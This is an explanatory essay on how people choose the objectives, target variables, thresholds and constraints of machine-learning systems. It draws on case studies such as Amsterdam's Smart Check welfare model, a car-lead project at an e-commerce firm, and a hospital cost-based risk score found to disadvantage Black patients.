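# Human choices in deploying a machine-learning system: objectives, constraints, trade-offs and incentives

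## How a machine-learning system is built and who makes which choice

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes largely from patterns in data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, video recommendations, chatbots and much of the control of self-driving cars work this way. Before any such system runs, people decide what it is for, which data go in, which mistakes matter most, and when it is good enough to use. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), a philosophical paper about machine learning in research, argues that such choices largely shape a system and that they carry values.

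Writers on the subject easily forget that people make these choices. Lehr and Ohm (2017), in *Playing with the Data*, a guide to machine learning for legal scholars, proposed a quick check of what a writer names as the decision-maker. If it is nearly always a "system" or "algorithm", and hardly ever a programmer or statistician, the writer is probably treating the software as if it had come into being by itself.

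### A small example: scoring patients for extra care

Suppose a hospital runs a programme in which nurses telephone and visit patients after they go home. The hospital discharges a thousand patients a month, and the programme has places for 50. The hospital wants software to suggest who should get a place.

The engineers start from records of past patients. Each record holds facts that staff knew on the day of discharge, such as age, diagnoses and earlier admissions. It also shows whether the patient was back in hospital within 30 days. This is the *target variable*, the quantity that the engineers train the model to predict. Each patient's value, 1 for a return and 0 for no return, is that patient's *label*, and the labelled records together are the *training data*. Here the labels come from the admissions system. In other projects people write them by hand, as in the spam filter example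 in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), where people mark each e-mail as spam or not spam. A return within 30 days is only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the need for help that the hospital cares about.

The *model* is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, which engineers call parameters. Facts about a patient go in and a score between 0 and 1 comes out. At the start the parameters are arbitrary and the scores worthless. To improve them the engineers need a measure of how wrong a score is, and that measure is the *loss function*. A common one squares the gap between label and score:

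loss = (label − score)²

A patient who came back and had a score of 0.7 adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. A patient who stayed at home and had a score of 0.2 adds (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04. The average over the two is 0.065. Training makes many small changes to the parameters, each meant to lower that average across all the records. Afterwards the model can score patients whose outcomes over the next 30 days are not yet known.

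To turn scores into decisions, the hospital also needs a *decision threshold*, the score above which the system acts, in this case by adding a patient's name to the nurses' list. The hospital can set the threshold by weighing how harmful each of the two possible errors would be (missing a patient who needed help, calling one who did not), or by counting the places available. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), a set of theses on applied machine learning, takes the second approach. It argues that resources are always finite, so a model should be judged on the top *k* cases, the ones staff can act on, and that the size of *k* is a political and institutional choice. If the hospital pays for 100 places instead of 50, the system selects more patients even though the model is the same.

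Some models are trained without correct answers to copy. Suppose the hospital adds a chatbot that writes follow-up messages to patients. No record contains the right message, so reviewers or a second model score the chatbot's drafts. This score is a *reward signal*. Training on it, called reinforcement learning, makes high-scoring messages more likely. Someone has to decide what earns a high score, just as someone had to choose the 30 days.

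The *objective* is what people build the system to achieve. They first state it in words ("fewer patients coming back") and then turn it into a quantity to maximise or minimise. The European Commission distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose. In its example, an office assistant's objective may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a certain department with its work. Achieving that purpose also depends on the documents the staff supply and on how the assistant fits into their routine. Similarly, a hospital model can reach a very low loss but help nobody if the list arrives after the nurses have gone home.

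### Institutions, managers and engineers

Three groups make most of the choices. *Institutions* such as health ministries, insurers and hospital boards commission, fund or regulate the system. *Managers* set goals and budgets and decide whether to release a version to users (the *release decision*). *Engineers*, who here include data scientists, build and test the system. The groups can overlap. Lehr and Ohm point out that machine learning is sometimes the work of one data scientist and sometimes of hundreds of people.

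*AI Application Operations* (2026), a framework for running such systems inside organisations, describes a fairly typical division of labour. The data scientist leads on choosing, training and evaluating the model. A domain expert, probably a clinician in a hospital, helps to judge whether the model's behaviour makes sense and how it fails. A project manager or business analyst commonly joins when the team decides whether to deploy the model. Large organisations may add layers of approval to that decision. Robert Eardley, chief information officer of University Hospitals in Cleveland, told Becker's Hospital Review (*The AI and data rules CIOs won't leave behind in 2026*) that the health system was building tiers of approval so that low-risk tools could move ahead quickly.

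The people in these groups often work for different organisations. The *developer* builds a system and the *deployer* puts it to use. Hospitals, for example, often buy their models from the company that supplies their patient-record software. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) observed that an organisation adopting AI rarely makes all the relevant decisions itself. Others made many of them before the purchase, and some of the effects appear only once the system is in use. A hospital may therefore have decided to use a score but made nearly none of the choices that went into it.

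Researchers disagree about who should make these choices. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* says the data scientist should set out the options and their consequences, and the stakeholder should pick the objective, the definition of fairness and the resulting actions. That division seems less clear in practice. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), an interview study with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, treats the target variable as something that data scientists themselves construct. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that a small number of people usually make the consequential choices centrally. They would open every stage to collective input, even the choice of loss function, and they count everyone the system affects as a stakeholder, including the public. Their paper offers a theory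 of how to combine people's preferences but doesn't measure how concentrated the choices are now. Few people in the industry would be surprised to hear that they are concentrated.

The people who act on a system's output, such as the nurse with the list, also make choices. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) studies their position in employment services. In its model, a strategic decision-maker, such as a politician or regulator, sets the goals and chooses the algorithm. The algorithm recommends training courses or other support for each job seeker, and a practical decision-maker, the caseworker, makes the final decision. If caseworkers may overrule any recommendation, the strategic decision-maker has no control over which goals the service ends up pursuing. Limiting how many recommendations they may change does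 not fully solve this. The paper proves that even when the limit is a small fraction, a strategic decision-maker who ignores those changes will in some situations choose the wrong algorithm. Caseworkers also need someone to explain the goals to them before they can serve those goals.

### The decisions in order

On paper the decisions follow one another, and each leaves some trace that an outsider could later look for.

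| Decision | In the hospital example | Who usually decides | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Offer extra care to patients likely to return | Institutions and senior managers | A contract, a tender, a budget line |
| Target | Return within 30 days | Engineers, with advice from managers or clinicians | The definition of a metric; a column in the training data |
| Error costs | How many needless calls are worth one missed patient | Managers in principle, engineers by default | A line of code for the loss function; a threshold setting |
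| Constraints | No more than 50 places; no use of certain data | Institutions and managers; engineers turn the limits into code | A law, a policy, a contract clause, a check in the software |
| Weights among goals | How much fewer returns count against nurses' time | Managers, often on the strength of engineers' tests | Numbers in a settings file |
| Release | Whether the nurses start using the list | Managers, sometimes through a committee | A launch note, a signed test report |

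The squared loss above shows why the entry reads "engineers by default". It penalizes a score that is 0.3 too high as much as one that is 0.3 too low. If no manager says that a missed patient is worse than a wasted telephone call, the code will weight the two errors equally, and people may not notice that this was a choice. *AI Application Operations* recommends deciding before training how much weight each kind of error should get, and gives medical triage as an example where a missed patient may be far worse than a false alarm.

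Lehr and Ohm count eight stages in a project: defining the problem, collecting data, cleaning them, reviewing summary statistics, splitting the data into parts for training and testing, selecting a type of model, training it and deploying it. Most projects move back and forth among these stages. The hospital's engineers might discover while cleaning the records that the data omit patients who returned to a different hospital. They would then have to redefine the target, and perhaps the purpose too. The decision to release the system can also be reopened. Bachmann and colleagues want the people concerned to agree at the outset on the results that would justify deployment, but they concede that it may still be unclear after testing whether the system has met them.

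Lehr and Ohm call the first seven stages "playing with the data" and the last one "the running model". They complain that legal scholars wrote almost entirely about the running model, when it is often too late to intervene. A regulator can act earlier, while engineers are still working with the data, by demanding records or forbidding a type of model that nobody can interpret.

This is why the table's last column matters. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which deals with AI in public space, describes how context gets lost between phases. Assumptions made in framing the problem may no longer be visible at deployment, and the people who framed it may be unable to make sense of later failures. The European Union's AI Act is meant to preserve some of that context for the systems it classes as high-risk. The documentation listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV* includes the system's intended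 purpose, what the developer designed it to optimise for, the labelling procedures, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The list also covers decisions about trade-offs, but only those that arose in meeting the act's technical requirements, so a trade-off between profit and public access could be left out. Standalone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

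### Optimisation, and what "optimal" leaves open

Many of these decisions end up inside a mathematical problem of a standard form. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, describe its three parts. The *decision variables* are the quantities that the decision-maker can set. The objective is the quantity to maximise or minimise. The *constraints* are limits that any solution must respect. Training fits this form, with the parameters as decision variables and the average loss as the objective. So does filling the nurses' list. Write pᵢ for the score of patient i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the patient gets a place and 0 if not:

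maximise p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ, subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ 50

The solution is the 50 patients with the highest scores. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) describes constraints as marking out a region of acceptable options, inside which the search for the best one takes place. The constraints also need evaluating, because they may exclude very good options.

Laufer and colleagues argue that every part of this form contains a judgement about what matters and who is in charge. For example, a city that wants buses can let private companies maximise profit, subject to a contractual minimum of service in poor neighbourhoods, or it can have a public agency maximise access, subject to a budget. Both versions include access and money, but the neighbourhoods may get very different service. A company that maximises profit has no reason to exceed the contractual minimum, so it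 tends to provide exactly that much. Making a value the sole objective can also go wrong, because a car company that put safety above everything would sell cars that don't move.

Laufer and colleagues' main point is that solving a problem does not justify the way somebody posed it. Replacing "maximise" with "minimise" makes the worst possible plan the optimal one. More generally, *any* decision is the solution to some optimisation problem. For any list of patients, one can define an objective that equals 1 for that list and 0 for every other, which makes that list optimal. Calling a decision optimal without naming the objective and the constraints therefore gives no reason for it.

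The argument also applies when both objectives are ones a serious engineer might choose. Suppose the nurse-visit programme has one place left. The first candidate has an 80 per cent chance of returning to hospital, which the visits would cut to 75 per cent. The second has a 40 per cent chance, which the visits would cut to 20 per cent. If the objective is to reach the patients at highest risk, the place goes to the first candidate. If it is to prevent as many returns as possible, the place goes to the second, whose risk would fall by 20 percentage points rather than 5. Each choice is optimal for its objective, and more computing cannot determine which objective to use.

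Errors in the input estimates can lead to bad decisions even when everyone accepts the objective. Laufer and colleagues give the example of Harry Markowitz's method for choosing the best mix of assets. When investors tried it, it did worse than human judgement, and worse even than splitting the money equally, because it systematically put too much money into the assets whose estimates contained the largest errors. Choosing the highest numbers also selects those that are high by mistake, so a list of the 50 highest scores carries the same risk.

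None of this makes optimisation a bad tool, and Laufer and colleagues do not say it does. Writing a problem out in full at least lets other people read the objective and constraints and object to them. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) asks mathematicians which objectives and constraints they chose, what the consequences are in real life, and whether they simplified anything just to make the mathematics "nice". The last question matters in practice, since Laufer and colleagues report that people sometimes pick a loss function merely because it is easy to compute with.

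The written problem does not show why something is missing from it. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The analyst may not have known about these conditions, or may have known and left them out. The equations are the same in both cases, so anyone who wants to know which happened has to look at e-mails and minutes of meetings.

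## Deciding whether to build the system and what it is for

In the hospital example, the first choice, made before any data was involved, was to try to reduce readmissions by scoring patients. The hospital could instead have spent the money on telephoning every patient the day after discharge. An institution in this position has to decide whether a prediction about each person is the right tool at all, and what it wants the prediction for.

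### The case against predicting people's futures

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes the broadest argument that prediction is often the wrong tool. It defines *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. In its example of college admissions, a college does this if it uses a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predicted grades. The hospital's list also fits the definition. A rule that admits everyone above a certain test score does not, because it involves no machine learning. Nor does a model that imitates past admissions officers, because it copies their judgements rather than predicting an event.

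Wang and colleagues think that basing decisions on predictions hides the argument about who deserves what without settling it. A committee that writes a rule has to have that argument, and its goals often stay vague. Institutions like prediction because it seems to require only that they choose an outcome and then adopt whichever policy predicts it most accurately. Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 potential examples of this approach and chose eight consequential ones to study. These included COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use for defendants awaiting trial, and a tool that helps Allegheny County in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. They then checked whether seven objections applied to each.

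The most important objection is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. A score estimates how likely an outcome is under the practices of the time, but a decision helps only if it changes the outcome. The training records rarely show what would have happened had the institution acted differently. In the example of the nurses' last free place, the patient at highest risk gained least from visits. Wang and colleagues describe two students who are likely to drop out, one because of a planned move to another city and the other because of failing grades. They may have the same score, but extra teaching would probably help only the student with failing grades.

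Decisions can also change the outcome that the model predicts. A court that sets high bail because of a high risk score may make reoffending more likely. A score can also narrow the options that people consider. When a model predicts who will miss a court date, the natural response is to detain the people with high scores, but reminding defendants of their appointments reduced missed appearances in a study that Wang and colleagues cite. Developers could run experiments to measure the effect of each intervention. For loans, that would mean waiting years to see who defaults, and the results might not apply to another lender.

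Wisconsin scored pupils on their chances of graduating on time from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state's education department gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record how schools responded. The department therefore could not learn from its own data which responses helped.

Wang and colleagues set out to answer Kleinberg and colleagues, who think that many decisions need only a prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such decisions to taking an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because carrying one has no effect on the rain. Their main example is hip and knee replacement, which does little good to a patient who dies within the year. They calculated that giving the operations of the 10 per cent of patients at highest risk of death to lower-risk patients would avert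 10,512 futile operations. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. The model does not estimate who would benefit most from a new joint. Whether the exchange is acceptable also depends on how bad a delay is compared with a futile operation, and a forecast of deaths cannot determine that.

The other objections concern the prediction itself and how people respond to it. The recorded outcome may be a poor proxy for what matters, as when arrests are used to measure crime. The people scored may differ from those in the training data. One American pre-trial tool is used in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. Social outcomes are also hard to predict. COMPAS could use 137 facts about each defendant, but a simple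 model with two did almost as well. Errors can fall more heavily on some groups than others, and no adjustment to the algorithm satisfies every definition of fairness. Giving people a real chance to contest a decision takes explanations and staff, which reduces the promised savings. Finally, people adapt to the way they are scored. A proposed score for allocating kidneys by predicted years of life after transplant was rejected partly because it would have favoured younger patients and so weakened their incentive to look after failing kidneys.

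Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation is illegitimate until its developers and deployers show otherwise in each case. They ask for more justification when the state decides, when people cannot go elsewhere and when the decision imposes a burden such as detention. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday needs little justification. As alternatives they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or simple categories like the age bands and occupations that the United States used to decide who got the first COVID-19 vaccines. People could understand those categories, argue about them and plan around them.

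Their evidence is broad but not very deep. For 34 of the 56 combinations of system and objection, it comes from a closely related application or from the paper's own analysis. The exercise also identifies weaknesses in the systems but generally doesn't measure whether the officials or rules they replaced did worse.

### Human decisions also err

The strongest reply here is that a fault in a model is no reason to prefer a caseworker if the caseworker shares it. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and note that an official who decides by intuition need not state any goal, even vaguely.

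The best evidence for the reply comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, found that giving social workers access to an algorithm's risk score reduced harm to children, as measured by injuries and other hospital records. It also reduced racial disparities in how closely the agency watched families. The benefits appeared greatest for the fifth of children with the highest scores. The score summarised a family's history with social services, which seems to have helped workers respond to the family's current problems. The experiment is persuasive because it measured how the decisions affected children, which Wang and colleagues say accuracy figures do not measure.

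The experiment does not justify every tool of this kind. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which the Allegheny tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than those made before its introduction. Workers also still made the decisions in the experiment, and Wang and colleagues accept that their own objections are weaker when a score is only one factor among several.

Adding human oversight is not a sufficient safeguard either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews research in which algorithmic advice improved people's predictions, but people were usually wrong about when to depart from it. Some also used the advice in racially biased ways. An institution therefore needs to compare the results of whole arrangements (the caseworker alone, the caseworker with a score, a simple rule).

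### Why organisations drop AI projects

Such comparisons seem to play a small part in practice. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organisations abandon AI systems or never start them. They sorted reasons from academic papers, journalism and industry reports into six groups, then looked for them in two sets of cases.

One set of cases came from a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries, 91 involved an abandoned system, and in 85 per cent of these the system was already in use when it was abandoned. Ethical concerns contributed to the decision in 81 of the 91 cases, most often concerns about discrimination or threats to privacy and security. Feedback from outsiders, such as a public backlash or expert criticism, contributed in about half of the cases, and legal concerns in about four in ten.

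For the other set, Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects and five more that they thought their organisation should have abandoned. The reasons here look quite different. Technical difficulties, such as missing data or no agreed measure of success, came up in 14 of the 17 cases. Shortages of money, time or expertise came up in nine, and organisational problems, such as changing priorities or a lack of support from leaders, also came up in nine. Ethical concerns came up in three and legal ones in one. Many of the projects ended before release. One team that wanted to identify fishing operations with a high risk of labour abuse stopped at the planning stage, partly because it could not measure what it wanted to predict.

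Part of the contrast comes from where the cases were found. A database of controversies will be full of ethical complaints, and 28 volunteers from professional networks are too few to show how common any reason is. Still, the survey covers projects that were abandoned without making the news. Most respondents reported no particular process for deciding whether to go ahead. One respondent had warned a client about a model's false statements, but the client preferred to try an AI solution first.

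The stated reason for abandoning a system may not be the only one. When Stanford University withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics had faulted for misinformation, its spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. Projects that end for lack of money can also resume when funding returns, as several respondents expected theirs to.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to predict faulty welfare applications is unusually well documented because the city released the model and test results to journalists. The main account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

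In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each application for benefits and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. It wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, also mentions sparing honest applicants a needless investigation.

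Amsterdam knew the risks from a national scandal over child care benefits, in which the Dutch state had used an algorithm to profile parents and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. The government resigned over it in 2021. So the city chose a type of model that people can inspect. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The engineers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Smart Check estimated whether an application already contained an error, so it is a borderline case under Wang and colleagues' definition, but several of their objections still apply.

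The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the experiment, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights. It also argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with valuable input. The council had persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but it wanted the whole project dropped. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the problems were "unfixable".

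The first test, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, had no consequences for applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, even though nationality was not among its inputs. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few public bodies do, and found that caseworkers, unlike the model, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

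Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of the investigation, explains the correction. From several possible definitions of fairness, the city chose the one under which the model should wrongly flag the same share of every group. The engineers then reweighted the training records, changing how much an error on each one counted during training. Among applicants labelled as worth investigating, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among the rest. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and suspicion. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than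 caseworkers.

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. (The Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July, Lighthouse Reports from June to August.) The city wanted to know whether the model was unbiased and whether it found faulty applications better than caseworkers did. The model failed both tests. It was no better than caseworkers at picking the applications that deserved investigation, and the number of investigations rose when it was supposed to fall. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others.

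Lighthouse Reports has a partial explanation. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. A model trained on such data tends to flag too many people at a given threshold. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained why the bias had reversed. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced them, in which case the city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' earlier results.

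In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The project's manager had wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the model. Groot Wassink later told the city council that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

When the city ended the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers whose bias it had just measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept, and the city has postponed a promised report on human bias in the process several times. Berkers is right that stopping did not make the process fair, but the pilot gave the city no reason to prefer the model. The model erred against the same groups as the caseworkers, caught no more cases than they did, and sent more people to investigators.

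De Zwart questioned Smart Check's purpose, which reweighting could not have changed. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. That algorithm would also have made predictions about residents' finances, but a wrong prediction might have led to an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

### Who should decide

Amsterdam's elected city council first learned of Smart Check in March 2023, years after work began and in the same month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to vote. The Participation Council could comment on the system but had no power to reject it.

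Bachmann and colleagues propose that the people concerned decide collectively whether to build the system. In the simplest version, they vote yes or no before development begins. Alternatively, they can approve the system on the condition that it meets binding thresholds, agreed at the outset, on a few chosen measures. Choosing a few measures from a long list resembles electing a committee, and some voting methods would give each large group of voters some of the measures it cares about.

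Bachmann and colleagues suggest setting each threshold at the median of the groups' answers. Suppose five groups say that a model may wrongly flag at most 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 per cent of applicants. The median and the average are both 4. If the last group exaggerates and says 28, the average doubles to 8 but the median stays at 4, so the group gains nothing by exaggerating. Bachmann and colleagues know of no method yet for choosing measures and thresholds together that guarantees fairness to each group.

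Approval on conditions also leaves out people who would object under any conditions. The Participation Council thought the experiment should not happen at all, and someone with that view has no threshold to propose. A yes-or-no vote would have to come first, with "no" as a real possibility.

Bachmann and colleagues' proposal would be difficult to put into practice. Organisations often reuse a system for a new purpose, and each new purpose would need a separate authorisation, which could mean many votes. Most of the people affected are not experts, so they would need time, advice and perhaps a deliberative council to form a view, or else an advocacy group or regulator to speak for them. Developers can also override an inconvenient result by claiming technical necessity. Independent assessors might help with this last problem, though they can only make recommendations. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues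 (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose that such assessors interview everyone from an organisation's leaders to the affected communities, starting with what value the system is supposed to have. They have tried their method on two systems, one of which allocates housing assistance.

The hardest problem is deciding who votes and how much each vote counts. Bachmann and colleagues say only that people should settle this democratically too. In Amsterdam, about 35,000 people receive welfare and face the investigations, while many more residents help pay for the benefits. The two groups might well have voted differently on Smart Check, and someone has to decide which of them to ask before applying a voting rule.

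## Turning a goal into something the machine can predict

A model can't be trained directly on a purpose such as "find faulty applications", so someone has to pick a recorded quantity for it to predict. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants software to find "good" applicants for a sales job. The employer may care most about how personable applicants are but have no record of that, while sales figures are easy to monitor. If engineers train the model on past employees' sales, "good" comes to mean "high predicted sales". Social media companies do something similar when they use engagement as a proxy for what users value.

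*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) splits the work into two steps. First, people choose a rule g that turns the outcomes in an institution's records, U, into a target variable, Y = g(U). Y stands in for Y*, the thing the institution cares about but nobody has recorded. Then engineers train a model f to predict Y from other facts about each person. They can test f by comparing its predictions with the recorded values of Y, but testing g that way would require values of Y*. People therefore have to choose g using what they know about the subject, and a mistake in g will not show up in the figures that engineers normally check.

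The target also affects which groups a model favours. Passi and Barocas give three reasons: groups may differ in the quality being predicted, the records may measure it less accurately for some groups, and it may be harder to predict for some groups. An employer could often pick another target that serves the business equally well and excludes fewer people from one group.

### From "lead quality" to a credit score of 500

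Few researchers had watched a company make this choice when Passi and Barocas did their fieldwork. One of them worked as a data scientist at an American e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017, and the fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. The paper changes all the names. A subsidiary that it calls CarCorp collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit scores or short credit histories. Car dealers paid CarCorp for these details, which the trade calls leads. Over the course of one project, the staff replaced their goal four times:

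lead quality → financeability → a dealer's decision → credit-score range → score above 500

Brian, a project manager, started the project to improve "lead quality" so that dealers would keep buying leads. Colleagues disagreed about what quality was. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all accepted that a good lead brought business to the dealer, so the business team narrowed quality down to *financeability*, the chance that the person could get a loan through the dealer.

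Dealers approve loans by different rules, so a person whom one dealer turns down may get a loan from another. The business team and the data scientists therefore decided to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve the loan, which required data on dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it which people they had approved, and dealers had little incentive to share this information. The data scientists reported that matching was impossible without more of these data and urged the business team to invest in collecting them.

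Meanwhile the two teams looked for a substitute in the data they had. Credit scores matter a great deal to dealers, but American law bars CarCorp from getting a person's exact score from a credit bureau without consent. People had no reason to consent because CarCorp did not lend money. CarCorp did have an approximate range, such as 476–525, for about a tenth of its leads, from business partners and other sellers of leads. The business team asked whether machine learning could predict the range for the rest. Its analysts had found this hard to do with traditional statistics.

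The ranges overlapped between suppliers. One might use 476–525 where another used 451–500, so Alex, a data scientist, would have had to reconcile them before using them as labels. The business analysts offered a shortcut based on market analysis and word of mouth, which suggested that a score above 500 made a loan much more likely. The target became whether a person's score was above 500, and Alex could combine all the ranges that lay entirely below 500.

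That left the many people in the 476–525 range, who could be on either side of the line. Alex's models told them apart only slightly better than a coin toss, and free tax data by postcode didn't help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but would have had to pay before finding out whether it helped, and decided against it. Two months later the company halted the project.

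Alex blamed the data. Ron, a business analyst, thought the business team might have expected "magic". Ron said that scores above and below 500 were hard to tell apart because people have bad credit for thousands of reasons, many of which no record captures. By this point the staff were judging the project by its latest proxy and paying less attention to what dealers wanted from a lead.

Each replacement was sensible, but small mismatches can add up. Suppose four yes-or-no measures replace the original goal in turn, and each differs from what it replaces for one person in ten. If those are different people each time, the last measure differs from the original goal for four people in ten.

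The choice of proxy would also have changed who got a chance of a loan. A matching model could have sent someone with a score of 480 to a dealer who had lent to similar people before, while the model with the 500 line would have discarded that person. Matching isn't clearly fairer, though, because a model trained on dealers' past decisions would also learn their prejudices, while with the 500 line dealers might have met customers they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas don't say which is better, but they report that the staff never explicitly discussed such effects, and that missing data, cost and the demands of the task shaped the project far more than anyone's ethical views. They saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company, but chose this one because the reformulation was unusually easy to see.

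### A hospital score that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines an algorithm that was in use across the United States, unlike CarCorp's model, which never reached customers. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for programmes that offered extra nursing and appointments to people with complex health needs. The researchers obtained one large academic hospital's scores for 2013 to 2015, the data used to calculate them, and the patients' medical records and costs. Their main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital's programme automatically selected patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile. The hospital referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

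The developer trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Race was not an input. Yet Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

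The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap. They took the white patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among the patients selected automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The gap arose because the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients may have more trouble reaching a clinic or getting time off work. Black patients also trust the health system less on average, and some doctors treat them differently. Black patients therefore received less care and had lower bills,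 which the algorithm correctly predicted.

To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target and again leaving out race. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest. "Avoidable costs" are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target variable | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
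|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models are reasonably good at finding expensive patients and sick ones, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. Improving the cost model could not have done this, because the gap was in the costs themselves. The last model still falls well short of the simulated 46.5 per cent, probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which cannot be known in advance.

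The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3 per cent, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9 per cent.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them by repeating the analysis on its own national data for nearly 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted health, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

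New York's financial and health regulators also wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm under the name Impact Pro. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". They told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. In a passage of the letter quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, they objected to the prediction target because relying on past spending appeared to favour white patients, who had had better access to care.

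### Why accuracy tests could not find the error

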